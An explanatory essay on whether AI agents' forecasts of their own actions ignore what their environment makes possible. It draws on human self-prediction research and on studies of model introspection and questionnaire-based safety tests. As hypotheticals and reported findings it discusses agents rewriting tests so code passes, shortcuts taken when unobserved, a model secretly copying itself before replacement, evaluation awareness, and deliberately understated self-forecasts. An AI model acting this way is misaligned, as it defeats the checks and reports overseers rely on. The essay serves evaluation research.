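# Do AI agents' forecasts of their own actions ignore what their environment makes possible?

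## What the question asks and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending email. Developers usually give an agent rules about what it may do, and they can ask it beforehand whether it will follow them. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent whether it would ever rewrite a failing test to make its own code pass, and the agent may answer that it would not, or put the chance at 5%. That answer is a self-forecast, a statement a model makes before acting about how likely it is to take a given action in a given situation.

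Nobody has settled how much an agent's situation affects its forecasts of its own actions. The agent might base a forecast only on its stated intentions, in which case the forecast would be the same whether the forbidden shortcut was hard or easy to reach.

### How a model becomes an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

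The model therefore learns about its surroundings through text. Codex's opening prompt includes a note on which folders the agent can write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user before running a command. The note can be incomplete because it describes the sandbox, which limits what commands can touch but covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent could read that it can't write to a folder when one of those tools can.

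Predicting an action and taking it are different tasks for an AI agent, even though the same model does both. To forecast, the model reads a short description and writes a number. By the time it faces the temptation as an agent, its prompt also contains every command and error message since the start, perhaps including forty failed attempts to fix the same bug. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared twelve models' self-forecasts with their measured behaviour. In the tests that involved agents, the forecasting model saw only the opening state. The researchers caution that weak forecasts there may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.

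The length of a run also matters because small chances at each step accumulate. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, and the steps are independent, it will take the shortcut at least once in about 26% of 300-step runs. An agent that correctly predicts it would almost never take the shortcut at a given step could therefore still badly underestimate its chance of taking it during the run.

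Testers also have to define what counts as taking the action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To score a forecast about editing tests, testers check whether the test files changed. Because behaviour varies from run to run, they repeat the task and calculate the share of runs in which the agent takes the action. This share is the action's measured rate.

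That rate describes the model and its surrounding software together, which Anthropic defines as an agent for testing purposes. The same model may behave differently in other software, or if it recognises or suspects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out evaluation awareness as the reason some of the strongest models scored close to zero on harmful actions.

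### Why developers want forecasts

All that repetition takes a lot of computation. With 100 runs, an estimated rate of 4% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Testing three features of the environment, each with two settings, requires eight versions of a task. At 100 runs per version, that makes 800 runs, each of which may involve hundreds of tool calls. Blandfort and Pawar start from this problem. They point out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions with tools take a lot of work to construct and are hard to measure faithfully.

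A developer can get a forecast by asking the agent one question. The forecast is most useful for settings that nobody has tested, but only if it changes when the setting changes in a way that matters. A forecast that just repeats the agent's average over the tested settings gives the developer a number they already have.

### Affordances

The usual word for what surroundings make possible is "affordance", a noun the psychologist James J. Gibson made up in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception. He used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting. Since a child's knees are lower than an adult's, the same ledge can be a seat for one and not the other.

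An affordance in this sense does not depend on anyone's needs. A postbox affords posting letters even to somebody who has no letter to post. An affordance also does not depend on anyone noticing it, so people can be wrong about what their environment affords. A person who walks into a closed glass door, for example, has mistaken a barrier for an opening.

AI researchers have defined affordances in a way that a program can check. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) compare what an agent intends an action to bring about with what actually happens, representing each as a probability distribution. They count the action as an affordance in a given state if the distance between the two distributions is no greater than a chosen tolerance. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for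 one across the room, where the same command would close the hand on air.

Three kinds of affordance matter most for a software agent. One is tool access, meaning the functions, files, accounts and permissions the agent can use. An office assistant that can draft email but not send it cannot leak a document by email, even if it intends to.

Friction is the steps, delay or approvals that an action requires. Suppose an agent can get a customer's record either by submitting a form that a manager approves the next morning or by querying the database directly, which the rules forbid. Requiring two more approvals for the form leaves both routes available but makes the query more tempting.

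An agent has an opportunity when an undesired action is available, useful and likely to go unnoticed. For example, a bookkeeping agent has an opportunity if its accounts are off by 12 euros and it can enter an adjustment that nobody will review. When the accounts balance, it has no opportunity, because it can still enter an adjustment but would gain nothing by it.

Regulators use the word "affordance" more loosely. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, lists model capabilities, model propensities and model affordances separately as sources of large-scale risk. Its category "affordances and other systemic risk sources" includes tool access and human oversight, which directly affect what an agent can do, but also the number of users and the release strategy, which mostly do not. The European Commission describes the safety chapter, which contains this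 list, as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

### Commitments and propensities

A stated commitment is a rule, promise or intention expressed in words. It may come from the developer, who might write "never edit the tests" in the instructions, or from the model, which might answer a question with "I would not do that".

Propensity is how often a model takes an action when it is able to. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish this tendency from capability, which is what a system can do. The two are easy to confuse, since an agent that never misuses a tool may just be bad at using it. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, separate them by giving an agent two tools that would both finish its task. They explain what each tool does, warn the agent against the harmful one, and then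 make the safe one return errors. The agent is able to operate either tool, so choosing the harmful one reflects inclination rather than skill. A harmful tendency can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points to failures in which the system has the skill but a tendency distorts its decisions.

Romero and colleagues provide tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and conscientiousness. Each test uses items from ten contexts and gives a system a single score from −3 to +3. That score is a reasonable summary of a steady trait, but it averages out the differences in rate between contexts, which are of more interest for judging forecasts.

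### The hypothesis

In an invented example of the hypothesis, a coding agent must repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and its instructions forbid editing the tests. In one version of the task, the test files are read-only, though the agent could remove that setting with an extra command. In the other version, the files are writable and everything else is the same. Before the runs, the developers describe both versions to the agent and ask how likely it is to edit the tests in each. It forecasts 5% for the read-only version and 6% for the writable one. It then edits the tests in 4% of the read-only runs and 30% of the writable runs.

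The hypothesis is that this pattern is typical, so that when the stated commitment is held fixed, changing an affordance changes the agent's behaviour much more than its forecast. The forecast follows the commitment instead, so deleting the rule about tests from the instructions would readily change it. If forecasts rose and fell roughly in step with behaviour as testers locked and unlocked the files, that would count against the hypothesis. Evidence that an agent generally understates its misconduct would not support the hypothesis, because the agent could understate it by the same factor in every condition and still judge the lock's relative effect correctly.

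Such a forecast can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. First, the agent may not know that the affordance exists, because the description left it out or the agent misread it, as Gibson's pedestrian misread the door. It would then forecast 5% for both versions, and better information might fix the problem. In a simulated block-stacking task, Khetarpal and colleagues found that a planner with wrong beliefs about its affordances failed badly even when it could predict the result of every action perfectly.

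Or the agent may know the fact but give it no weight. It can correctly report that the test files are writable and still forecast 5% both times, reasoning that file permissions do not matter because it does not intend to edit the files. Telling this agent about the permissions will not help, since it already knows them.

In the invented case, the agent gives the open files a weight of only one percentage point, when the correct weight is 26 points. Distinguishing this from no weight at all takes many forecasts, because a one-point difference could be noise.

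Ignorance is easier to detect. A tester can ask what the agent is able to do before asking what it will do, and can request an item-informed forecast, which the model makes after seeing the exact test item and not just a summary. The tester can also ask a generic-agent question, which is about capable AI agents in general instead of "you". If the model's answer about agents in general changes with the lock but its answer about itself does not, the model evidently understands the affordance and is making an exception for itself.

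### Scoring the forecasts

Blandfort and Pawar use three measures, including signed bias and mean absolute error. Signed bias is the average of forecast minus measured rate. The invented agent's forecast is one point too high with locked files and 24 points too low with writable ones, so its signed bias is −11.5 points, which means it understates the behaviour on average. Mean absolute error ignores the direction of each miss and is 12.5 points for this agent.

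Their main measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is high when forecasts are higher in the situations where the measured rate is higher. Here the agent scores +1, as would any agent whose forecast rises with the measured rate, because there are only two situations. More situations make a high score harder to reach by luck, but the overall size of the forecast changes still doesn't affect the score. For example, forecasts of 5%, 5.5% and 6% correlate perfectly with rates of 4%, 17% and 30%. A constant forecast doesn't rank the situations, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero.

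Forecasters also care about calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated agent forecasts 6%, the action follows about 6% of the time. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate situations where the action is likely from those where it is unlikely. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen run in which the agent edited the tests had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run in which it did not, counting ties as half. With equal numbers of locked and writable runs, the invented agent scores 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts of exactly 4% and 30% would also score 0.73, because the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts.

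Calibration can also be misleading. Suppose another agent forecasts a 17% chance that it will edit the tests in both versions. Over an equal mix of runs, it does edit them 17% of the time, so it has zero bias and looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts ignore the lock completely.

The odds ratio measures the size of a change directly. The odds of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. Unlocking the files raises the odds of an edit from 4/96 to 30/70, a factor of 10.3. The odds in the agent's forecasts rise from 5/95 to 6/94, a factor of 1.2. Ratios of probabilities work less well because they can imply probabilities above 100%. The rate of edits rose 7.5-fold, and the same increase from a starting rate of 20% would give 150%. Multiplying the odds by 10.3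 instead raises 20% to 72%.

The measures come apart when four imaginary agents with the same behaviour make different forecasts:

| Forecast, locked / writable | Signed bias (points) | Mean absolute error (points) | Correlation | Discrimination | Odds ratio in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 6% | −11.5 | 12.5 | +1 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 17% / 17% | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1% / 9% | −12 | 12 | +1 | 0.73 | 9.8 |
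| 4% / 30% | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 | 10.3 |

The agent that forecasts 1% and 9% predicts better behaviour than it shows in both versions, but it estimates the effect of the lock almost correctly. The first four measures barely distinguish it from the agent that forecasts 5% and 6%. Only the odds ratio clearly separates the two, so a test of the hypothesis needs a measure based on it. One such measure is affordance sensitivity, the change in the forecast divided by the change in behaviour, both in log-odds.

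## Why a forecast might follow intentions and miss circumstances

The hypothesis closely follows a finding about people. Psychologists have long asked people whether they will vote, give blood or finish painting the living room, and then checked whether they did. In some experiments they also changed how easy the action was, much as the developers in the invented example did by unlocking the test files.

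### Intentions and reminders

The central result comes from *Self-Predictions Overweight the Strength of Current Intentions* (Koehler and Poon, 2006). In one experiment, participants estimated how likely they were to take part in a later web survey for a student's research project. Koehler and Poon told some of them that their help was crucial, and others that it would merely be helpful. The participants who heard "crucial" reported stronger intentions and gave higher forecasts, but the wording made relatively little difference to how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began barely changed the forecasts but substantially raised participation.

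Koehler and Poon argue that when people forecast their own actions, they start from the strength of their current intentions, because that is easy to judge, and then adjust too little for whatever will help or hinder them. When they asked university students about giving blood at a campus clinic two weeks later, the students' forecasts rose much more steeply with the strength of their intentions than actual donations did. Only 20% of the students gave blood.

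Intentions are still a reasonable starting point for a forecast. Prestwich (2015) cites a review of 422 studies and 82,107 participants in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of about 0.53. A correlation can't establish that intentions cause behaviour, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, gathered 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen participants. According to Prestwich, a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A forecaster who treats an intention as nearly decisive therefore gives good evidence too much weight.

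Later work found more examples of helpful circumstances that people undervalue. Wudarzewski (2011), in *Great Expectations*, offered participants a reminder service for a task they had to come back and complete. Reminders typically helped, but participants accepted them only when they were free. In The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, a psychologist describes a programme for students who were trying to save money. Those who filled in a progress report every two weeks were more successful than those who didn't, though both groups had made identical forecasts at the outset. People who underestimate such aids will also use them too little (*Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities*, 2010).

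When the economists Letzler and Tasoff reduced friction by simplifying a task, more people completed it, but the Press Herald reports that people's beliefs about what they would do did not change. The forecasts became more accurate only because the completion rate rose closer to what people had predicted. Someone who looked only at bias would have concluded that people had become better forecasters.

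### Forecasts about other people

People predict other people's actions much more accurately than their own. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people think they are more generous than their peers because they are too cynical about their peers or too charitable about themselves. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures. Before a charity sale of daffodils, 83% of students said they would buy one and expected 56% of their peers to do so, but 43% bought one. In a laboratory game where each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said they would cooperate and expected 64% of others to, and 61% did.

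People were even a little too generous about their peers, so the cynicism explanation fails. In two further studies, Epley and Dunning found that people readily use information about how often a population does something to predict others' behavior, but are unwilling to use it to predict their own.

Those experiments concern the overall level of the forecasts. Balcetis and Dunning came closer to testing the hypothesis by varying the situation. They asked students how likely they and other students would be to help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. In one version the student was alone, and in the other they were in a group of three. The researchers then staged the accident in front of different students.

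| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | about 90% | about 90% |
| Forecast for other students | 72% | 50% |
| Students who helped | 50% | 23% |

The company of other people isn't strictly an affordance, but the same calculation applies. In log-odds, the change students forecast for others was 0.78 times the real change, while the change they forecast for themselves was about zero. They judged the group's effect on others fairly well, even though their forecasts for others were 22 and 27 points too high.

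Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, describes two more of Balcetis and Dunning's experiments. In one, students put in a bad mood by a boring video gave 23% less to charity. In the other, students marked their own quiz, and those who were anonymous cheated more. Students who forecast what others would do expected both effects but underestimated them, and they expected neither effect in themselves. Anonymity is the kind of opportunity that matters for agents, because it makes misconduct less likely to be discovered.

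Dunning thinks that people know others act under constraints but see their own actions as products of their character and plans. This tendency may depend on culture. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from collectivist cultures generally predicted their own generosity more accurately. In one of their studies, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away if asked. A week later, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

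### Barriers that people do take into account

A study of shoppers also gives evidence against the idea that people's forecasts miss circumstances simply because people forget about obstacles. Researchers interviewed 211 shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project. Among the 130 whose results they later obtained, the average forecast of finishing within 30 days was 92%, but only 75% finished. The researchers had asked some shoppers to think about obstacles and competing demands before forecasting. This should have lowered the forecasts if shoppers had simply forgotten about these barriers, but it made no reliable difference.

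A telephone survey about projects that people had not yet started gave a similar result. On average, respondents forecast a 67% chance of finishing within three months, but only 31% did. Thinking about barriers first again did not lower the forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts statistically for each person's ratings of likely barriers did not make them more accurate, so people seemed to have already allowed for the barriers they could name. The forecasts were still too optimistic, and more so for people with stronger intentions.

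In a third study, 266 students estimated how likely they were to give blood within about eight months. Some first read lists of things that might get in the way, such as forgetting the date or being afraid of needles, and things that might help. The lists made students agree more strongly that obstacles could affect them (5.4 on a nine-point scale, against 4.7 without the lists), but didn't change their forecasts. Forecasts were about 11 percentage points higher for each extra point of intention, also measured on a nine-point scale.

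This is hard to reconcile with the jigsaw experiment, where students knew about the group and gave it no weight. Perhaps people readily admit that they might run out of paint, but are reluctant to admit that an audience or a promise of anonymity would change their conduct, because that is unflattering. If so, forecasts about forbidden shortcuts should be among the least accurate, since predicting that one would take a shortcut also means admitting to something bad. Another possibility is that people are good at spotting barriers to a project but don't recognise a group of bystanders as one.

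People's sense of how hard something will be gives some information about whether they will do it. According to the US National Cancer Institute, it accounts for about 2% of the variance in behaviour on average, beyond what intentions explain, and up to 12% for very difficult behaviours such as quitting smoking.

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed studies of whether attitudes predict behaviour and concluded that they do so best when both concern the same action and the same target. A person's general concern for the environment is a poor guide to whether they will return their glass bottles this week. Similarly, asking an agent whether it respects its instructions is a poor test of how well it can predict whether it will edit a test file it has permission to change.

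Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is about how people explain their own behaviour. In one experiment, they asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their actions, they often rely on the same plausible theories that an onlooker would use, rather than on inside knowledge of the causes.

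### Possible causes in language models

Researchers have suggested several other reasons a language model could make the same kind of error, and more than one could apply to the same model.

The simplest explanation is that training text gives a model a general picture of AI assistants and little other information on which to base a forecast. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that the text a model first learns from can't contain records of that model's behaviour, because the model did not exist when people wrote it. Later training gives it little incentive to predict its own behaviour. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' self-descriptions are generic.

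But a general picture can include circumstances. The students in the jigsaw experiment had a general picture of other students that included the effect of a group. To explain why a model would ignore a lock on the test files, we also have to assume that training text mostly describes assistants by the rules they follow and seldom by how many commands they would need to reach a forbidden file. It would count against this explanation if unlocking the files raised a model's forecast for AI agents in general but not its forecast for itself, or if a model could predict how it differs from other models better than those models could.

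Another explanation is that a model doesn't need to represent how often it does something, such as editing tests, in order to produce text. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece of text, given everything in the prompt, whereas the rate of editing tests is a property of many runs across many projects. To forecast that rate, the model would have to imagine a fair sample of the situations that fit the description, predict its action in each and average the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider this much harder than predicting one response, especially when the behaviour is rare.

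Suppose ten projects fit a description. The agent edits the tests in 1% of runs on nine of them and in 95% of runs on the tenth, where an error in the tests makes them impossible to pass honestly. Its overall rate is 10.4%, but if it imagines a typical project, it will forecast 1%. If models forecast by simulating themselves, their forecasts should be most accurate for one exactly specified situation. Forecasts that were just as poor for a single situation as for a broad class would count against this explanation.

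A short description may also leave out what the agent would discover by acting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire in which a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has the chance to copy itself secretly, and then has to say whether it will. They contrast this with what an agent in a similar position might receive: a jumble of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about switching to a new model tomorrow. The opportunity isn't stated in any of these, so the agent would have to work out what the email meant and what it could do about it.

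The questionnaire in this example makes the shortcut more obvious than it would be in practice, while a description of a coding task may omit the forty failed attempts that make cheating tempting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues that found a similar effect in people, whose answers to a moral problem diverged more from their behaviour when they had less information about its context. Showing the model the full record of a run up to just before the decision would test this explanation. If its forecasts still ignored the lock, missing information could not be the reason.

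Training may also reward answers that sound good. Developers commonly have people or other models compare two answers, then train the model to give answers more like the preferred one. A rater who reads "I would never edit the tests" usually can't check it, and may well prefer it to "I would do it in about 30% of runs if the files were writable." Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower on average than their answers to the same question about a generic agent.

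Self-flattery would hide the effect of a lock only if it pushed forecasts so low that the lock could not lower them further. Something like this happened when Blandfort and Pawar gave models only an abstract description. The models almost always denied that they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, or use a harmful tool in PropensityBench. Researchers could test this explanation by asking about behaviour that is neither good nor bad, such as which of two search commands an agent will use. If the agent's forecasts ignored tool access there too, self-flattery could not be the cause.

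Finally, a model could misreport on purpose. It might be able to predict that it will edit the tests in 30% of runs but answer 5% so that people keep trusting it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young review evidence that models sometimes deceive people without being told to, which makes this possible in principle. Deliberate misreporting is hard to distinguish from a trained habit of giving attractive answers, because both produce forecasts that are too low. But deliberate misreporting should depend on the stakes. If a model gave the same low forecast whether or not an honest one would lead to retraining, that would be weak evidence that it was misreporting on purpose.

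Blandfort and Pawar tried the list experiment, a method survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Respondents usually see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference in the average count shows how many people accept that statement, without anyone admitting to it individually. The list experiment revealed no hidden admissions wherever direct questions had failed, and the test had enough data to detect them. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, although a sufficiently careful liar would also adjust its counts.

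Another result from the same study suggests that direct questions keep models from reporting some of what they can predict about their own behaviour. When models chose which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, their answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with the measured rates, compared with 0.04 when they stated a rate for themselves. A comparison doesn't require a model to admit to misbehaving often. It may also be an easier task, so the difference doesn't show which explanation is right.

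### The argument against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young combine several of these points into a broader argument against questionnaire-style safety testing. In these tests, a language model gets a short description of a scenario, often with a list of answers to choose from, and the tester uses its response to draw a conclusion about something as broad as safety or ethics. In one example from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe and entertained or expose the child to something potentially lethal.

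They define safety as how a system tends to behave. A questionnaire can measure this only if the model's answers match what it does when software connects it to tools, and if its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others. They focus on the first assumption, which they call scaffold-generalization because "scaffold" is their word for the software around the model.

They compare a model answering a questionnaire with an agent at work. The model reads a few tidy sentences, while the agent receives a long stream of mixed material, and even small changes in wording can alter what a model writes. The model picks from a few options, but an agent that controls a keyboard and mouse can in principle do anything a remote worker can. An agent also acts over many steps, so early mistakes can lead to more. The scaffold may prompt it to plan, reason or consult a memory, which can change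 the result a great deal. On one puzzle they cite, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%.

Even if all this is true, one could defend the questionnaire as a way for the model to predict what the agent would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reply that this requires the model to know how the agent would behave and report it reliably. They doubt that current models have the knowledge, and they expect honest reporting to become the larger problem as models improve. They conclude that testers have to put agents in realistic environments with real opportunities to misbehave and observe what they do.

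The best reply is that a test need not resemble what it predicts. Psychologists can use a questionnaire about extraversion to predict how people behave at parties, as long as the answers correlate with that behaviour. Evidence that agents act differently from chat models doesn't rule out such a correlation, and a forecaster who knows about the agent's tools could allow for the difference. Blandfort and Pawar cite some studies in which models' stated values or preferences predicted behaviour in specific settings, and others that found persistent gaps between the two.

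Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept part of this reply. They call scaffold-generalization an open empirical question and say that valid questionnaires would be extremely valuable. They suggest checking whether an assessment can identify models that researchers have trained to misbehave. They also object that one can't assume agents' behaviour is already known when the assessment is supposed to reveal it. But developers can measure behaviour in some settings, compare it with the forecasts, and rely on forecasts for other settings only if the ones they checked were accurate.

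The reply works better for narrow forecasts than for broad verdicts. A developer can measure whether a model correctly predicted its behaviour on one coding task with writable test files. But the model's choice to protect an imaginary child can't establish that it is trustworthy in general. Even a good record on narrow forecasts may not carry over to a setting that makes different actions possible, because, if the hypothesis is right, the model may not be able to judge how those differences will affect its behaviour.

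### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Psychologists can usually test a person's forecast only once. If someone gives themselves a 70% chance of finishing a fence and doesn't finish it, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Psychologists therefore have to average over many people, who differ in ability, circumstances and honesty. With an AI agent, developers can save the starting state, ask the same question a thousand times and run the same task a thousand times. This shows them how often that agent completes the task in that situation and how much its forecasts vary.

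Asking people for a forecast can also change what they do. In one voting experiment, everyone asked to predict whether they would vote said they would, and they then voted substantially more often than people who weren't asked, so the asking made their forecasts more accurate. With an AI agent, developers can avoid this effect by asking one copy of the model for the forecast and running the task with another copy that hasn't seen the question.

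The largest difference is that Koehler and Poon's participants had intentions when they made their forecasts and could keep them largely unchanged until the day of the survey. A language model may have no such intentions. If it writes "I would not edit the tests" in answer to a question, a later run won't contain that sentence unless somebody puts it in the prompt. Both runs use the same trained network, which may have stable tendencies, but nobody has shown that the sentence describes one of them.

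An agent that makes the same error as people might therefore be giving too much weight to a rule in its instructions, or to a habitual way of describing AI assistants, rather than to an intention. Developers can tell these possibilities apart in ways that psychologists can't. They can delete the rule and see whether the forecast changes, or copy the agent's earlier promise into its prompt and see whether it edits the tests less often.

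## Experiments on predicting a single answer

Most experiments on whether language models can predict themselves concern one answer to one question. A researcher asks a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a question, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would favour the cautious option. The researcher also asks the question itself in a separate conversation and compares the answer with the prediction. For example, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France should have predicted "a" as the second letter.

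These experiments take little time to set up and run, because nobody has to build an environment with tools and an answer takes seconds. The forecast is also easier than the kind developers want from an agent, because it concerns an exact prompt rather than a broad class of situations. A model that fails at this easier task is unlikely to predict what it will do over 300 steps.

A model can forecast its own answer correctly without using self-knowledge, though. Almost any model could predict that another will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Researchers therefore choose questions on which models differ, and ask a second model to forecast the first one's answers. If the first model forecasts its own answers better than an equally well-informed second model does, they say it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the second model lacks.

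### Training a model to predict itself

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one task a model predicts its own output, in another it predicts which of two rules it will follow, and in a third it identifies what it can influence. The third task is the closest to affordances, since an agent that wrongly thinks it can't change a file will misjudge its options. But a model that knows exactly what it can change may still mispredict whether it will make the change.

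*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 47% on the dataset overall. Training a model to predict itself raised its score on the output-prediction task from 26% to 41%.

In their main experiment, Binder and colleagues recorded a model's answers to many prompts. They finetuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) to respond to questions about those answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They finetuned a second model on the same facts about the first one, and tested both on new prompts.

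Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o was generally more capable and was trained on the same records of Llama's answers, but it predicted those answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more finetuning, its forecasts shifted towards the new behaviour. A model that had only memorised its old answers would have kept predicting them.

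The trained models were also fairly well calibrated. When a model's answers to a prompt varied, the probabilities it forecast tended to track how often it gave each answer.

The success did not extend to harder tasks. Models could not reliably predict properties of longer pieces of writing. They also failed to predict whether they would change an answer when the user replied "Are you sure?". This second failure is more relevant to agents because it concerns how a model reacts to outside pressure. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar failure, in which models denied that they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

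### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by self-simulation, which means working out the answer it would give and then reporting the property it was asked about. If asked for the second letter of its answer about France, it could internally compute "Paris" and then write "a". It could do this without knowing anything about its habits, just as a person can find out which of two jokes they prefer by reading both.

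Self-simulation would explain many of the results. A second model can't simulate the first, because it would compute its own answer instead. If finetuning changes a model's answers, the simulation changes with them. A model can compute a one-word answer before writing anything, but to predict how a long story ends, it would first have to work out most of the story.

Simulating its next step would also let a model's forecast reflect the affordances described in its prompt. Suppose a coding agent is about to either edit a test file or ask the user for help, and the prompt says that the file is writable. A simulation from that same prompt should reflect whatever effect the word "writable" has on the agent's next step, even if the model couldn't explain that effect. Simulation would be much less useful for a forecast made before the run, because the model would have to imagine the events leading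 up to the choice, such as forty failed fixes that make it tempting to cheat by editing the test.

A model could therefore predict single answers well and still, at the start of a project, give the same forecast whether files are locked or writable. Even a forecast made just before the decision may be wrong, because asking for it changes the prompt. A model may react differently to "Would you edit the tests?" than to a failing test.

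### Disputes about privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether a model shows privileged access if it predicts its own behavior better than one other model does. The other model may do worse because it had different training data or learns differently. A person may predict their own restaurant order better than a stranger could, but their twin might do just as well. Song and colleagues therefore compared models with others of varying similarity, including near-copies trained the same way from a different random start.

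They tested 21 open models without finetuning. The first experiment used pairs of sentences with a small difference that made one ungrammatical. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, and separately asked the model which was better English. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but the strengths of the two preferences were only weakly related. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

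A model's stated judgements also tracked the probabilities of a near-copy about as well as its own. Only comparisons with quite different models showed a significant drop, and it was small. The second experiment asked which of two words was more likely to come next. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, on which two models couldn't agree just because both knew the right answer. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model predicting itself.

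These results don't refute the Llama result, because the two studies test different abilities. To predict a second letter, a model has to work out an answer, while the grammar task asks it to report a preference that it normally expresses only by being more likely to write one sentence than another. Song and colleagues also tested models that had no practice at the task, and they accept that larger, closed models might do better. But their objection to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is still valid. A stronger experiment would train near-copies of Llama to predict it and measure how much of the 17-point gap remained.

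A model can also appear to know something about itself when it is only reading its own text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. Song and colleagues later found that the model's reports depended on the sentence's style, not the actual temperature. Another model could judge the temperature equally well from the same sentence.

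There is also newer evidence for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helped to predict its behaviour, then substituted explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed.

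Developers could use accurate forecasts whether or not they came from privileged access. If another model predicts an agent better than the agent predicts itself, developers can use that model's forecasts instead. The students in the jigsaw experiment were much better at predicting how a group would affect other people than how it would affect themselves. Privileged access matters mainly because it would give developers a reason to expect good forecasts in situations where nobody has recorded the agent's behaviour.

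### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

Some newer tests cover decisions that a model reaches only after writing out its reasoning, which is closer to an agent's situation. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) generated 750 ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They asked each tested model to reason step by step and then give the probability that it would choose each of two actions. They also asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning, and, separately, to give its immediate judgement.

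GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate judgements were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that models have access to decisions they have not yet reasoned through. But their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the model gives one action 60% after reasoning, an immediate judgement of 95% gets a penalty of 0.56, while a forecast of 50% gets only 0.02. So on dilemmas that leave it undecided, a model could improve its score by moving its forecasts towards 50%, without foreseeing where its reasoning would lead.

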